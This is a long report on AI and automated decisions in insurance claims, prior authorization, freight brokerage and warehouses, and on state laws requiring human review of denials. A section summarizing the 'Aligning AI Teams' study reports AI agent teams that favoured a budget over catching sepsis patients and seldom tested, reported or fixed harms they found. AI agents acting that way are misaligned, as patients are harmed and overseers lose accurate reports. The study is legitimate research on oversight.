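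The 95 percent figure for nursing facilities is still hard to explain by chance or missing paperwork alone. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concludes that insurers initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. The contractor naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, processed half of the requests and denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent where insurers processed requests themselves and 9 percent at other contractors. Insurers overturned 97 percent of naviHealth's appealed denials. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7 percent of its own appealed nursing facility denials.

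If an insurer reverses nearly every appealed denial, either its first reviewers are applying the wrong standard or its appeals staff are granting appeals regardless of merit. TechTarget quotes the inspector general's suggestion that contractors and their parent companies may follow different policies or interpret Medicare's rules differently. A company could test which explanation is right by having its appeals staff decide a sample of unappealed denials without knowing the first decision. Neither the naviHealth figures nor the 90 percent error rate that plaintiffs allege for its prediction software, nH Predict, isolates the software's effect.

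The three largest insurers denied requests for the most expensive care more often than other insurers did. MedCity News reports that CVS Health denied 80 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals, Humana 72 percent and UnitedHealth 71 percent, compared with 42 percent at the other insurers combined. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* traces some high denial rates to contractors. It recommends that CMS collect data on individual requests, including the treatment and the contractor involved. CMS did not explicitly accept or reject the recommendation.

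Even patients who win an appeal get care late. KFF notes that an initial denial delayed this kind of care by five to six days on average, and many patients owe a daily hospital charge during that time. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports that 17 percent of those who appealed nursing facility denials waited ten days or more for a decision.

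### Review by someone outside the insurer

The insurer itself decides the first appeal, and KFF's overturn rates are for this stage. In Medicare Advantage, if the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent review entity. Medicaid managed care and the Marketplace have no such automatic step. HHS OIG's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* lists limited access to external medical review among its concerns about Medicaid plans.

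Independent review may change an insurer's behavior before an outsider sees the file. The inspector general has suggested that insurers examine appeals more carefully when they know an independent reviewer will see any denial they uphold. A reversal by that reviewer also hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's published quality score. KFF suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to deny freely and concede whenever someone appeals.

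Either explanation would raise the overturn rate in Medicare Advantage even if its first decisions were no worse than Medicaid's. But automatic review can't account for every high overturn rate. UnitedHealth overturned 81 percent of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans, which have no such review, while the other Medicaid insurers with usable figures overturned between 22 and 48 percent.

Automatically sending lost appeals to an independent reviewer helps people who would otherwise have given up. It doesn't help those who never appealed, and the reviewer may receive an incomplete file. To cover all denials, an outside body would have to examine a random sample of them, as the inspector general's auditors did.

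### Who gets as far as an appeal

Even if reviewers treat everyone equally, a group that appeals less often will have a smaller share of its wrongful denials corrected. Suppose two groups of patients each receive 200 wrongful denials, and every appeal against one succeeds. If the first group appeals 30 percent of them and the second 10 percent, 140 wrongful denials remain in the first group and 180 in the second. The overturn rate is 100 percent in both groups, so comparing overturn rates would not reveal this difference.

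CMS's totals by contract can't show whether patients who are poorer, sicker or from racial minorities appeal less often. FinanceBuzz reports that CMS has said it will not enforce a requirement for insurers to analyze health equity in prior authorization, which makes such comparisons less likely. The evidence on who can use an appeal is therefore mostly indirect.

A patient who cannot read a denial notice may never appeal it. In the Oregon audit, one patient's medical records described the patient as "Spanish-speaking only," but the subcontractor sent the denial notice in English and had no process for sending it in any other language. Another subcontractor tried twice to fax a notice to a doctor, then deleted the fax when both attempts failed. The patient received a letter, but the doctor, who was best placed to argue the case, did not. A third notice, about wound supplies after surgery,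 went out 48 days after the request, although the limit was 14 days.

Illness also makes it harder to appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. The inspector general does not say that all these denials were wrong, and some residents may already have been receiving enough care. But people frail enough to live in a nursing home will often depend on a relative or the facility to file an appeal. The Medicare Rights Center, a patient advocacy group, says that denials prompt nearly a third of the calls to its helpline. Some callers do not know how to begin an appeal or cannot wait for it to be decided.

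Figures from traditional Medicare suggest that people with the best cases do not always appeal. In 2022, patients or providers appealed 19.6 percent of denials for scheduled ambulance transport and won 26.3 percent of those appeals. For medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs and artificial limbs, they appealed only 1.5 percent of denials but won 63.9 percent of those appeals. Perhaps they appealed only the clearest equipment cases, or many suppliers sent a new request instead. Ambulance companies, which bill for repeated trips, may also have more reason and more staff to pursue a refusal than a patient who needs one wheelchair.

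A doctor's office with a billing department can file routine appeals that a small practice would abandon. If an insurer relied only on appeals to correct its software, it would mainly fix errors that affect patients of large hospitals.

### WISeR's first results

Contractors in the WISeR pilot earn a share of the savings when a refused request does not end in a paid claim, but they lose that share if the patient wins on appeal.

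CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes other measures to make careless refusals unprofitable. The company bears the cost of reviewing each resubmitted request, and CMS pays it only once per patient, regardless of the number of reviews. CMS also audits decisions and can cut a company's pay or remove it from the program if its decisions are inaccurate.

These penalties may be weaker than they sound. An appeal is possible only after treatment, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), so a company can still earn its share when a patient gives up on treatment. In 2022, appeals overturned 1,323 of the 72,029 prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare, or 1.8 percent. If WISeR's rate were similar, companies would lose their payment on about two in every hundred denials. This is a rough estimate because the treatments differ.

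Low quality scores reduce a company's payments under WISeR by only 5 to 10 percent, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the program. EFF has campaigned against the program's secrecy and reads the records critically, but this figure comes from CMS's own reporting guide. The threat of removal from the program could be more serious than these cuts, if CMS is willing to carry it out.

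The same records show that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, the Washington contractor Virtix Health, refused more requests than it approved. Some of the refused requests may have been for treatments Medicare should not cover, since CMS chose the services for their history of waste and fraud. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS a month before the launch that its software was not ready, and said it would approve every request automatically until it was. A high approval rate under that arrangement would not be evidence of accurate review.

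In Texas, physician reviewers seem to have changed many of the initial results. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62 percent of requests were approved initially, and 84 percent were approved after physicians reviewed the rest. If both figures describe the same requests, physicians approved about 58 percent of those they reviewed. This is encouraging evidence that they did not simply sign off on refusals, but it also means that the first stage was a poor predictor of the final decision. Without an independent check, nobody can say whether the physicians approved the right cases.

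The pilot reduced treatment. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarizes a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA that compared the six pilot states with other states over the first six months. Relative to the other states, use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15 percent and use of the other targeted services by about 20 percent. Use of services outside the program did not change significantly, so a general decline in medical care is an unlikely explanation.

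The effect on Medicare patients may have been larger, because the study's data also included people with other insurance. If half of the patients in the data were subject to WISeR and only their care changed, a 15 percent fall overall would mean a 30 percent fall among them.

Whether this was a good result depends on which treatments disappeared. Levin-Scherz describes the targeted procedures as low-value care but adds that some patients might benefit from them. Refusals, backlogs and doctors no longer requesting approval would all reduce treatment, and the study's totals do not distinguish between them. Medical providers in Ohio told CMS about patients crying in pain while they waited for an answer. Those complaints do not establish how common such harm was, and the totals would fall by the same amount whether or not an untreated patient needed the procedure.

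Judging the pilot would require complete figures on approvals, refusals and appeals, and a re-review of a random sample of refusals. In June, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), a member of Congress from Washington state, asked CMS for such figures for each state, including dismissed requests and the reasons for them. Two of the companies referred journalists' questions to CMS, according to Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

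### Property and freight claims

Property and freight claims appear to have no comparable public record. State regulators collect yearly counts of the auto and home insurance claims that companies close with and without payment, but these can't be used to calculate how often denials are overturned. A claim closed without payment may have been smaller than the deductible, and a settlement that is too low counts as paid. Property insurance also has no standard appeal that every company must offer and report, so if a driver persuades an adjuster to add $800 for hidden damage, the change may not appear in any public total.

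Even less is publicly known about freight disputes. If two pallets are crushed, their owner and the carrier settle the dispute under a private contract, and usually only disputes that reach a court become public. A trucking company may not know that a broker's software has blocked it, so an appeal rate near zero would not show that the blocks were justified. The carrier's or broker's own files could show how many claims or bookings the software refused, how many people objected, and how many refusals staff reversed. An independent reader could also review a random sample of the refusals that nobody questioned.

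## What companies and surveys report about AI agents in use

Insurers and logistics companies hold the records that would show how well their AI agents perform, but they publish little of this information, mostly in press releases and articles by executives. Although these are statements by interested parties, they are useful for learning how a system is meant to work, especially when two accounts of it differ.

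### Allianz's agents for spoiled food

When a storm cuts the power in Australia, many households claim for spoiled food at the same time. The German insurer Allianz launched a system called Project Nemo in July 2025 to handle such claims under 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* explains the process with an imaginary customer, Laura in Adelaide, who claims $250 after a 20-hour outage.

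At Allianz, seven agents work on a customer's claim for spoiled food. A planner agent starts the work, and a cyber agent oversees data security. A coverage agent checks that the policy includes spoiled food, a weather agent looks for a storm that matches the claim, and a fraud agent looks for signs of dishonesty. A payout agent then calculates the amount. An audit agent reviews the process and writes a summary for an employee, who decides whether to pay. Allianz says a claim reaches this last step less than five minutes after it is filed.

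Allianz's accounts differ on what the employee has to check. Maria Janssen, an executive at Allianz Services, states in the same article that "payout decisions are never automated." Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, published in March 2026, mentions only that experienced claims handlers receive potential rejections. Both could be accurate if handlers approve most payments quickly and examine likely refusals closely. But if handlers now see only the likely refusals, Nemo, like many health insurers, requires human review only before refusing a claim.

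Allianz would have a financial reason to make that change. If 2 percent of the recommended payments were wrong and the average payment was $250, checking every payment would save at most $5 per claim, which buys very little of a handler's time.

Janssen claims an 80 percent reduction in processing and settlement time. One article gives the old processing time as four days or more and the other as around seven days, while both put the new time at about a day or less. Thomas Baach of Allianz Technology explains that small claims used to wait after a disaster because staff were busy with complex ones, so much of the improvement may come from a shorter queue. Faster settlement benefits Laura, but it does not show whether the agents make the right decision. Neither article reports how many claims Nemo recommends refusing or how often handlers disagree.

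According to Allianz, managers have dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with claim outcomes, and handlers receive training in challenging its recommendations. The dashboards could reveal a sudden change, such as a rise in refusals after a software update. They are less useful for finding errors that handlers also miss, because when the software wrongly recommends a refusal and the handler agrees, the recommendation and the outcome match.

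### Larger systems at the same insurer

Allianz's pet insurance business in Germany goes further than Nemo in automating claims. Software reads the vet's invoice, checks details such as the date and policy number, and compares them with the policy. When the software is uncertain, it sends the claim to staff. In 2025, Allianz processed 49.7 percent of these claims without human involvement. Customers can always contact a person, but the company does not say whether the automated decisions include refusals.

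This is hard to reconcile with Janssen's description of "human-in-the-loop" as a core principle across all of Allianz's AI applications, unless the term has a broad meaning. Under Allianz's definition, which is broad, designated people monitor the AI's use and can intervene or correct outcomes. That even covers someone who watches totals on a dashboard, though a customer might reasonably expect the phrase to mean that a person approves each decision.

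Allianz is also developing agents with the AI company Anthropic to handle several steps of motor and health claims, from taking in documents to processing the claim. Employees are to take over "especially in sensitive or very complex cases." The announcement gives no test for deciding which cases qualify and no figure for the promised faster first payments. The companies are also building systems that log every decision with its rationale and data sources.

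By contrast, the Insurance Copilot that Allianz introduced for car claims in Austria in 2024 answers adjusters' questions about a case. The adjuster decides what to ask and processes the claim. An agent for motor claims could do much of that work before an adjuster opens the file, so the adjuster would have fewer chances to notice something odd.

*Allianz Partners transforms claims, targeting €300M in profit uplift*, by the software vendor Otera, describes the most autonomous arrangement. Otera says that agents at Allianz Partners, Allianz's travel insurance and assistance business, carry out entire processes "without human intervention", while staff handle exceptions and can trace, explain and override any action. Otera is marketing its software, so it may exaggerate the agents' independence. Insurers may also exaggerate the role of their staff when addressing customers.

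### C.H. Robinson and the thinner record in freight

C.H. Robinson, an American freight broker, manages 37 million shipments a year. In *AI is powerful. Human expertise makes it matter*, its chief executive, Bozeman (2026), describes AI that automates repetitive tasks, assesses risks such as severe weather and shrinking truck capacity, and recommends ways to save customers time and money. Employees use the recommendations to solve customers' problems. The article appeared in *Fortune* as commentary, and the company was a partner of the magazine's technology conference.

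Bozeman argues that nobody can train an agent to manage a generic shipment, because no such shipment exists. An employee may know which day a customer's orders arrive, or that a two-hour delay could affect a patient waiting for care. This fits the field evidence that overrides work best when staff have facts the software lacks. However, brokers have a commercial interest in making this argument to customers who are wondering whether they still need a broker.

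The article does not explain which bookings an agent can make alone, what triggers a referral to staff, or what the company logs, and it gives no override rate. Bozeman writes that "early results prove" the combination of people and AI works, but provides no results. The missing details matter because the company handles roughly 100,000 shipments a day. If software referred even 1 percent of them, staff would have about 1,000 to examine daily.

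DHL, the German logistics group, describes a similar change across the industry. Its latest trend report finds that AI is beginning to plan, decide and act in supply chains, in addition to supporting staff, according to MHW Magazine's *Logistics enters new AI era as systems begin acting autonomously*. The report is a logistics company's view of where its own industry is heading, not a record of how a particular system performed. Amazon's internal documents about its staffing software, described earlier, are more informative about overrides because they include managers' objections as well as the company's plans.

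### What an override rate would and wouldn't reveal

Publishing override rates would be an improvement, but they are easy to misread. A low rate could mean that the agent is accurate or that handlers have stopped checking its decisions.

A low override rate can mean that the agents are accurate or that handlers miss their errors, and an independent audit could show which. If an insurer's agents recommend refusing 500 claims and handlers reverse 25 of those recommendations, the override rate is 5 percent. If an outside expert then reviews 100 of the 475 refusals that the handlers upheld and finds that the insurer should have paid 10 of those claims, that suggests about 48 wrongful refusals among the 475. If all 25 reversals were right, the handlers caught only about a third of the wrongful refusals.

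The auditor would also need to know what the handler saw. A log of the agent's decision, rationale and sources, like the one Allianz and Anthropic are building, helps to trace an error to a document. But it can't show whether the handler opened that document, and the written rationale may not match what produced the decision. A research prototype described in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* also records whether the underwriter accepted, modified or overrode the recommendation. To judge the review, the auditor would still need a record of what the underwriter opened and for how long.

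### Surveys of insurers, warehouses and the public

Surveys cover many more companies than these accounts do, but they also rely on what respondents choose to report. Regulators in 16 states carried out the NAIC survey of 93 health insurers. NAIC (2025) found that 84 percent, or about 78 companies, were using AI or machine learning in some capacity. The questionnaire, NAIC's *Health Insurance AI/ML Survey Questions* (2024), asked companies to answer yes or no on whether they currently used AI or machine learning, and had separate questions for those planning or exploring its use.

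Adding those companies raises the figure to 92 percent. Poon Affat (2025), in *Healthcare AI*, compares this with 88 percent for auto insurers, 70 percent for home insurers and 58 percent for life insurers. NAIC surveyed the other lines earlier, so health insurers may lead partly because they answered later. These figures also don't show how far companies rely on agents, because an insurer with a single fraud model counts the same as one whose agents process whole claims. The breakdown by task is more informative. It shows that far more companies used or explored AI for approvals than for denials.

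The chapters on AI testing and governance in the NAIC staff report *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* also rest on the companies' own answers. An insurer can truthfully report that it tests a model for bias and still miss discrimination in its final decisions, because reviewers may apply the same advice unequally, as Green and Chen's participants did.

The most detailed survey of logistics comes from a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Mecalux, a company that sells warehouse systems. Mecalux also gave the laboratory its seed funding, according to the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics. The survey covered nearly 2,000 experienced supply chain and warehouse professionals in 21 countries. Maritime Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational* (2026) reports what the respondents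 allow agents to do without human approval:

| Decision | Share of agent uses that need no approval |
|---|---|
| Moving inventory | 51% |
| Correcting data | 42% |
| Making commitments to customers | 22% |
| Making financial decisions | 12% |

Agents usually work within set limits while employees monitor them and can step in. Companies seem to give agents the most freedom where mistakes are easy to undo. For example, a worker can move a misplaced pallet back. But data corrections are riskier than they look. If an agent wrongly changes a product's weight from 12 kilograms to 1.2, later software may put too many on one pallet, and the original figure may be gone by the time anyone looks for the cause.

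The survey's best-known finding is that 57 percent of organizations expect AI to "make or execute" more than a quarter of their warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028. That wording covers both systems that choose which goods to transfer and systems that only carry out transfers under a manager's standing rule. The answers are also forecasts, and about three quarters of the applications had been at their current stage for less than a year.

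Respondents reported at least moderate improvement in 81 percent of their uses of agents, but significant gains that someone had measured and documented in only 36 percent. Companies with comprehensive, enforced rules for AI were twice as likely to report such documented gains from agents (46 percent against 23 percent). The difference remained after the researchers accounted for region, industry, budget and stage of deployment, but they caution that it does not prove the rules caused the gains. A company that enforces its rules probably also requires its staff to document results, so it would report more documented gains even if its agents worked no better.

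People subject to insurance decisions are much less enthusiastic. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,488 American adults. For each of eight healthcare tasks, respondents chose whether AI should do it alone, do it with a final human review, or have no part in it. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that only 5 percent would let AI decide health insurance claims without human review, and 46 percent wanted it to have no part in those decisions. By comparison, 26 percent would let AI translate for a patient on its own, and 12 percent wanted no AI in translation.

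A clinician's signature would satisfy people who want a final human review, but not the 46 percent who object to any AI involvement. The survey question covered claims decisions in general, so the answers do not show whether people would mind an automatic approval as much as an automatic denial. Distrust of insurers may explain part of the result. Insurance Journal's *Americans Reject Use of AI for Medical and Coverage Decisions* (2026) reports that patients trust doctors more than health insurers to use AI in their interest.

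This evidence contains little about reviewers' daily work. Adjusters, insurers' clinicians and dispatchers could report how long they spend on a file and how managers react when they overrule the software, but apparently no one has published a survey of them on these questions.

### When several agents share a case

A reviewer of Laura's claim receives the audit agent's summary after several other agents have finished. If the coverage, weather, fraud and payout agents were each right 98 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right on about 92 percent of claims. Nearly 80 claims in every 1,000 would have at least one mistake, though some of those mistakes wouldn't affect the decision. But errors are often not independent, because one agent can use another's output as evidence.

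For example, the weather agent might look up the wrong postcode and find no storm. If the fraud agent receives that result, it may flag the claim as suspicious. The handler would then see two reasons in the summary to refuse Laura's claim, "no matching weather event" and "fraud indicators," though both come from the same mistake. Agarwal and colleagues found the same double counting in radiologists, but here the handler can't see that the reasons share a source. Allianz does not describe how Nemo's agents pass on their findings, so its system may or may not have this weakness.

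A second agent can catch some errors before a person sees them. In the underwriting prototype, a critic agent checks every stated fact against the application and the insurer's guidelines, and the main agent then revises its recommendation. On 500 test cases, adding the critic reduced the rate of unsupported claims from 11.3 percent to 3.8 percent. The system wrongly recommended accepting 5 risky applications, down from 18. The median time per case rose from 15 to 20 minutes, compared with two hours for a person working alone. The test treated experts' decisions as the correct answers, so human underwriters scored 100 percent by definition, and the test can't show whether the system was better than a typical underwriter.

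The critic had the clear job of checking one recommendation against a file. It is harder to get a team of agents to pursue a goal that doesn't belong to any one step.

### Diffused responsibility among agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders each wrote one. All nine agents ran on the same Anthropic model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five models, usually about 30 times for each arrangement.

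The instructions set two goals that no program could meet at once. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching the required 27 would bring the average cost to at least $1,445, while a program that stayed within budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half of the cases. An insurer creates a similar conflict when it tells its agents to approve all necessary care and meet a savings target.

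Teams usually gave more weight to the budget than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team caught about 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's behavior on another task.

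The main explanation Srinivasan and colleagues propose is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Agents in a team tended to stick to their assigned parts. They were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they discovered fewer of its harmful results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found.

The table shows how several changes affected the share of sepsis patients caught, compared with the ordinary team and averaged across models. The last column shows the part of each gain that statistically disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it.

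| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points | Share linked to testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program, and seems to have worked by making each part more cautious. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy in both programming tasks, although with one model it only partly closed the gap in news recommendations. The gain from group chat was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

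Some remedies that a manager might try first did not reliably help. These included telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, requiring coders to report concerns to the manager, and having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. The underwriting critic may have done better because its task was narrower, it had the whole application to check, and it had no second goal that conflicted with accuracy.

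The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good but not conclusive. The study did not randomly assign which teams tested or fixed their programs, so something else could explain both the testing and the better results. Another AI model recorded these behaviors from the transcripts and already had each program's final result, which could have biased its findings. It had to support them with quotations, which reduces that risk but does not remove it. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

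Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. When teams using an older model, Opus 4.1, had an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command, an AI model scored their proposals higher on ethics than a single agent's. All the experiments used Anthropic's models, and none included insurance claims, freight or a human reviewer.

The remedies are still cheap enough for an insurer to try. An audit agent that only summarizes the other agents' findings is closer to the peer reviewers that failed than to the safety lead. The insurer could instead give one agent the original claim, responsibility for the final result and the power to reopen any earlier step. The human handler needs the same access because that agent can also be wrong. The insurer could test both by planting a wrong postcode in a test copy of a claim and checking whether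 either one corrects it.

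## Laws that require human review of automated decisions

Companies largely decide for themselves how closely staff check automated decisions. The main exception in the United States is health insurance. More than a dozen states now regulate AI in coverage decisions, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), and most of them require a clinician to be involved before an insurer denies care. European law covers a wider range of decisions, including some about drivers and warehouse workers, but it often guarantees human review only after the decision.

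### Who may deny care

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120*, 2024). Only a licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions. Because the ban covers modifications, an insurer that wants to approve only ten of twenty requested therapy sessions also needs a clinician to make that decision.

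The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) copies much of California's wording. The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) allows AI to conduct the first review of a request, but not to be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading it. Downgrading includes treating an urgent request as routine, which a patient might notice only as a slow answer. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) lets AI "participate in decision-making processes" but requires a human review before a denial.

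| Law | Who reviews a denial | What the reviewer must do | Information for the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Consider the doctor's recommendation, the medical history and individual circumstances | Reasons, criteria, and the responsible professional's name and phone number |
| Washington SB 5395 | Licensed professional working within their scope of practice | Same as California | Credentials of the professional with "clinical oversight" |
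| Iowa HF 2635 | Physician in the same or a similar specialty, if a physician made the request | Make the decision and sign the specific reasons | Reasons, reviewer's qualifications, appeals process |
| Georgia SB 444 | Human reviewer, with a clinical peer participating | Not specified | No new requirement |

Iowa's rule against relying solely on AI took effect in July 2026, but the requirements in the table apply only to requests made on or after January 1, 2027. Georgia's law also takes effect on January 1, 2027.

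California's phone number requirement is modest but useful because it gives the patient's doctor a particular person to question. Washington's notice could be less informative, because the professional with clinical oversight might be a medical director who supervised the work but never opened the file.

Summaries of these laws can make them sound stricter than they are. RISE and *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) both describe Georgia's law as requiring a licensed provider to review and approve a denial. The statute requires only that a clinical peer take part in the review and that software not "supersede" the peer's judgment. Other Georgia rules on utilization review may require more, but the new law contains no instructions for the peer.

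### Who pays for a violation

The penalties in these laws fall on the company. California's regulators can fine an insurer for each failure, after offering a hearing, and a willful violation by a health plan is a crime, according to the legislative summary published by CalMatters. Iowa's insurance commissioner can impose the state's general insurance penalties and, if violations form a pattern, suspend an organization's authority to conduct utilization review. Georgia's law adds no penalty of its own.

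A fine doesn't necessarily help the patient. In California, for example, fines go into state funds. Iowa's law provides a more direct remedy when a reviewing organization breaks the rules on auditing a doctor's bill, such as by missing a deadline. The organization must approve the claim and pay it with 10 percent interest. The law has no equivalent remedy for a patient whose request a reviewer denied without reading it.

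Legislators have been slower to settle who is liable when a clinician fails to correct the software. States introduced about 20 bills on AI liability in the first half of 2026 and passed none, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). One bill would stop developers and deployers from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI broke the chain of causation. That would be close to a legal remedy for Elish's moral crumple zone, since the company could no longer argue that the clinician alone caused the harm.

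### Reduced payments and disclosure

An insurer can also cut a payment without denying the claim. In downcoding, for example, a doctor bills for a long, complex visit, and the insurer changes the billing code to one for a simpler visit and pays less. Like a low settlement for a damaged car, this is an adverse decision on a claim that the insurer records as paid.

The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026), in force since July, bars insurers from relying solely on automated means to downcode a claim for lack of medical necessity. Someone must first review the patient's medical record, but that person need only be "an employee or contractor of the insurer," so a billing clerk could apparently do it. Silverboard and colleagues describe this step as review by a healthcare professional, which the statute does not require.

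The Indiana law is stronger on appeals. Insurers must give doctors at least 180 days to appeal and must accept appeals of similar cases in batches. If software wrongly cuts $30 from the payment for each of 400 visits, contesting one cut isn't worth a doctor's time, but contesting all $12,000 together may be.

Illinois has the more careful rule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act*, which takes effect in 2028, requires a person to make or review every reduction of a doctor's claim and to consider the information the doctor submitted with it. If the doctor disputes the result, a second reviewer who has experience providing the service and did not make the first decision must examine all the records supplied. The insurer is responsible for any contractor it delegates this work to. The state's insurance department can punish violations of the process, but it can't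 issue a binding decision on whether a particular reduction was correct.

Indiana also requires insurers to disclose when they use AI to refuse prior authorization or to downcode a claim. From 2027, Utah will require disclosure to the state, doctors and patients. A general notice that an insurer "uses AI" helps patients little because it doesn't show whether the software recommended the denial or only turned a fax into searchable text.

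Requiring insurers to report to regulators could be more useful. Silverboard and colleagues write that Washington insurers must report how many requests they denied with the help of AI. Maryland insurers must report their adverse decisions every quarter, including the type of service and whether they used AI or other software, and the state's commissioner can investigate a sharp increase. These reports would begin to fill a gap in the federal appeal records, which do not separate denials that involved AI from the others. But their usefulness depends heavily on the definition of AI assistance. If it includes reading faxes, nearly every denial will count, and the figure will be of little use for assessing automated recommendations.

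### Medicare Advantage and employer plans

A federal rule that CMS issued in 2023 and that took effect in January 2024 requires Medicare Advantage decisions about medical necessity to be "based on the circumstances of each specific individual", as KLRD quotes it. A physician or another health professional with appropriate expertise must review denials.

Under guidance CMS issued in February 2024, an insurer may use an algorithm to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility, but it can't end coverage based on that estimate alone. It must reassess the patient and find that the patient no longer qualifies. CMS later proposed further protections against biased AI but left them out of its final rule for 2026.

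According to appeal records, five months after the rule requiring expert review took effect, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed nearly every nursing facility denial that patients appealed. Either some insurers were not complying, or the initial expert review did not prevent many denials that the insurers themselves later reversed. Without comparable figures from before the rule, it is impossible to know whether it helped.

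Medicaid's rules for private plans are older and do not mention AI. They require a person with appropriate expertise to decide on a denial, and the audited Oregon plan sometimes broke this requirement.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law that covers employer health plans, entitles workers to a "full and fair review" of a denied claim. Under the Labor Department's regulations, the person who reviews the appeal can't be the one who made the first decision or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to that decision. If the denial rests on a medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a health professional with suitable training.

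These are good rules for an appeal, but they do not expressly require a clinician to make the first decision, so a worker who never appeals may not benefit from them. According to KFF, the Labor Department has not explained what a full and fair review requires when an insurer uses AI.

ERISA also requires employers to act in their workers' interest and monitor the companies they hire. In principle, this duty could require an employer to ask its claims administrator how often clinicians reverse the software's recommendations. KFF notes that workers have not yet won lawsuits against employers for breaching this duty over health plans. A worker who sues over a denial can usually recover the cost of the benefit, but not compensation for harm caused by going without treatment.

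State laws fill few of these gaps, because ERISA exempts self-insured employer plans from state insurance regulation. In these plans, which include most workers with coverage through an employer, the employer pays claims from its own money and often hires an insurer to process them. Two neighbors in Iowa might have cards from the same insurer and need the same operation. If the first neighbor's employer bought insurance and the second's is self-insured, only the first has a right under Iowa law to a reviewer in the surgeon's specialty. The insurer may choose to treat both the same way. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials, but the pledge is voluntary.

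### Refusals that need no clinician

Almost all the state laws apply only to decisions about medical necessity, so they may not cover administrative refusals. This distinction is reasonable when the question is whether a policy had expired, but it is harder to defend when the administrative question depends on a medical one. For example, a plan might cover reconstructive surgery but exclude cosmetic surgery. Using software to label an operation cosmetic involves a judgment about the patient's body, but the insurer might record the result as a simple exclusion.

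Property insurance has less specific rules. In 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and at least 25 states had based guidance on it by April 2026. The bulletin covers every type of insurance that states regulate and every stage from pricing to claims. It states that existing laws against unfair practices and discrimination apply to decisions made with AI, that insurers should adopt written policies and controls, and that regulators may ask for details of testing, outcomes and vendors.

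The bulletin does not require a person to review each denial. It lists the extent of human involvement in the final decision as one factor in how strict an insurer's controls should be. That makes sense if the involvement is effective, but an insurer could also justify testing its software less by citing a reviewer who approves everything. This is the false sense of security that Green warns about.

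New Jersey bill A5494 would prohibit insurers from letting AI make the final decision to deny a home, auto or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*). It had not become law as of September 18, 2026. Two months later, lawmakers were considering four bills on AI in employment, housing and insurance decisions (Brodner, 2026, *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*).

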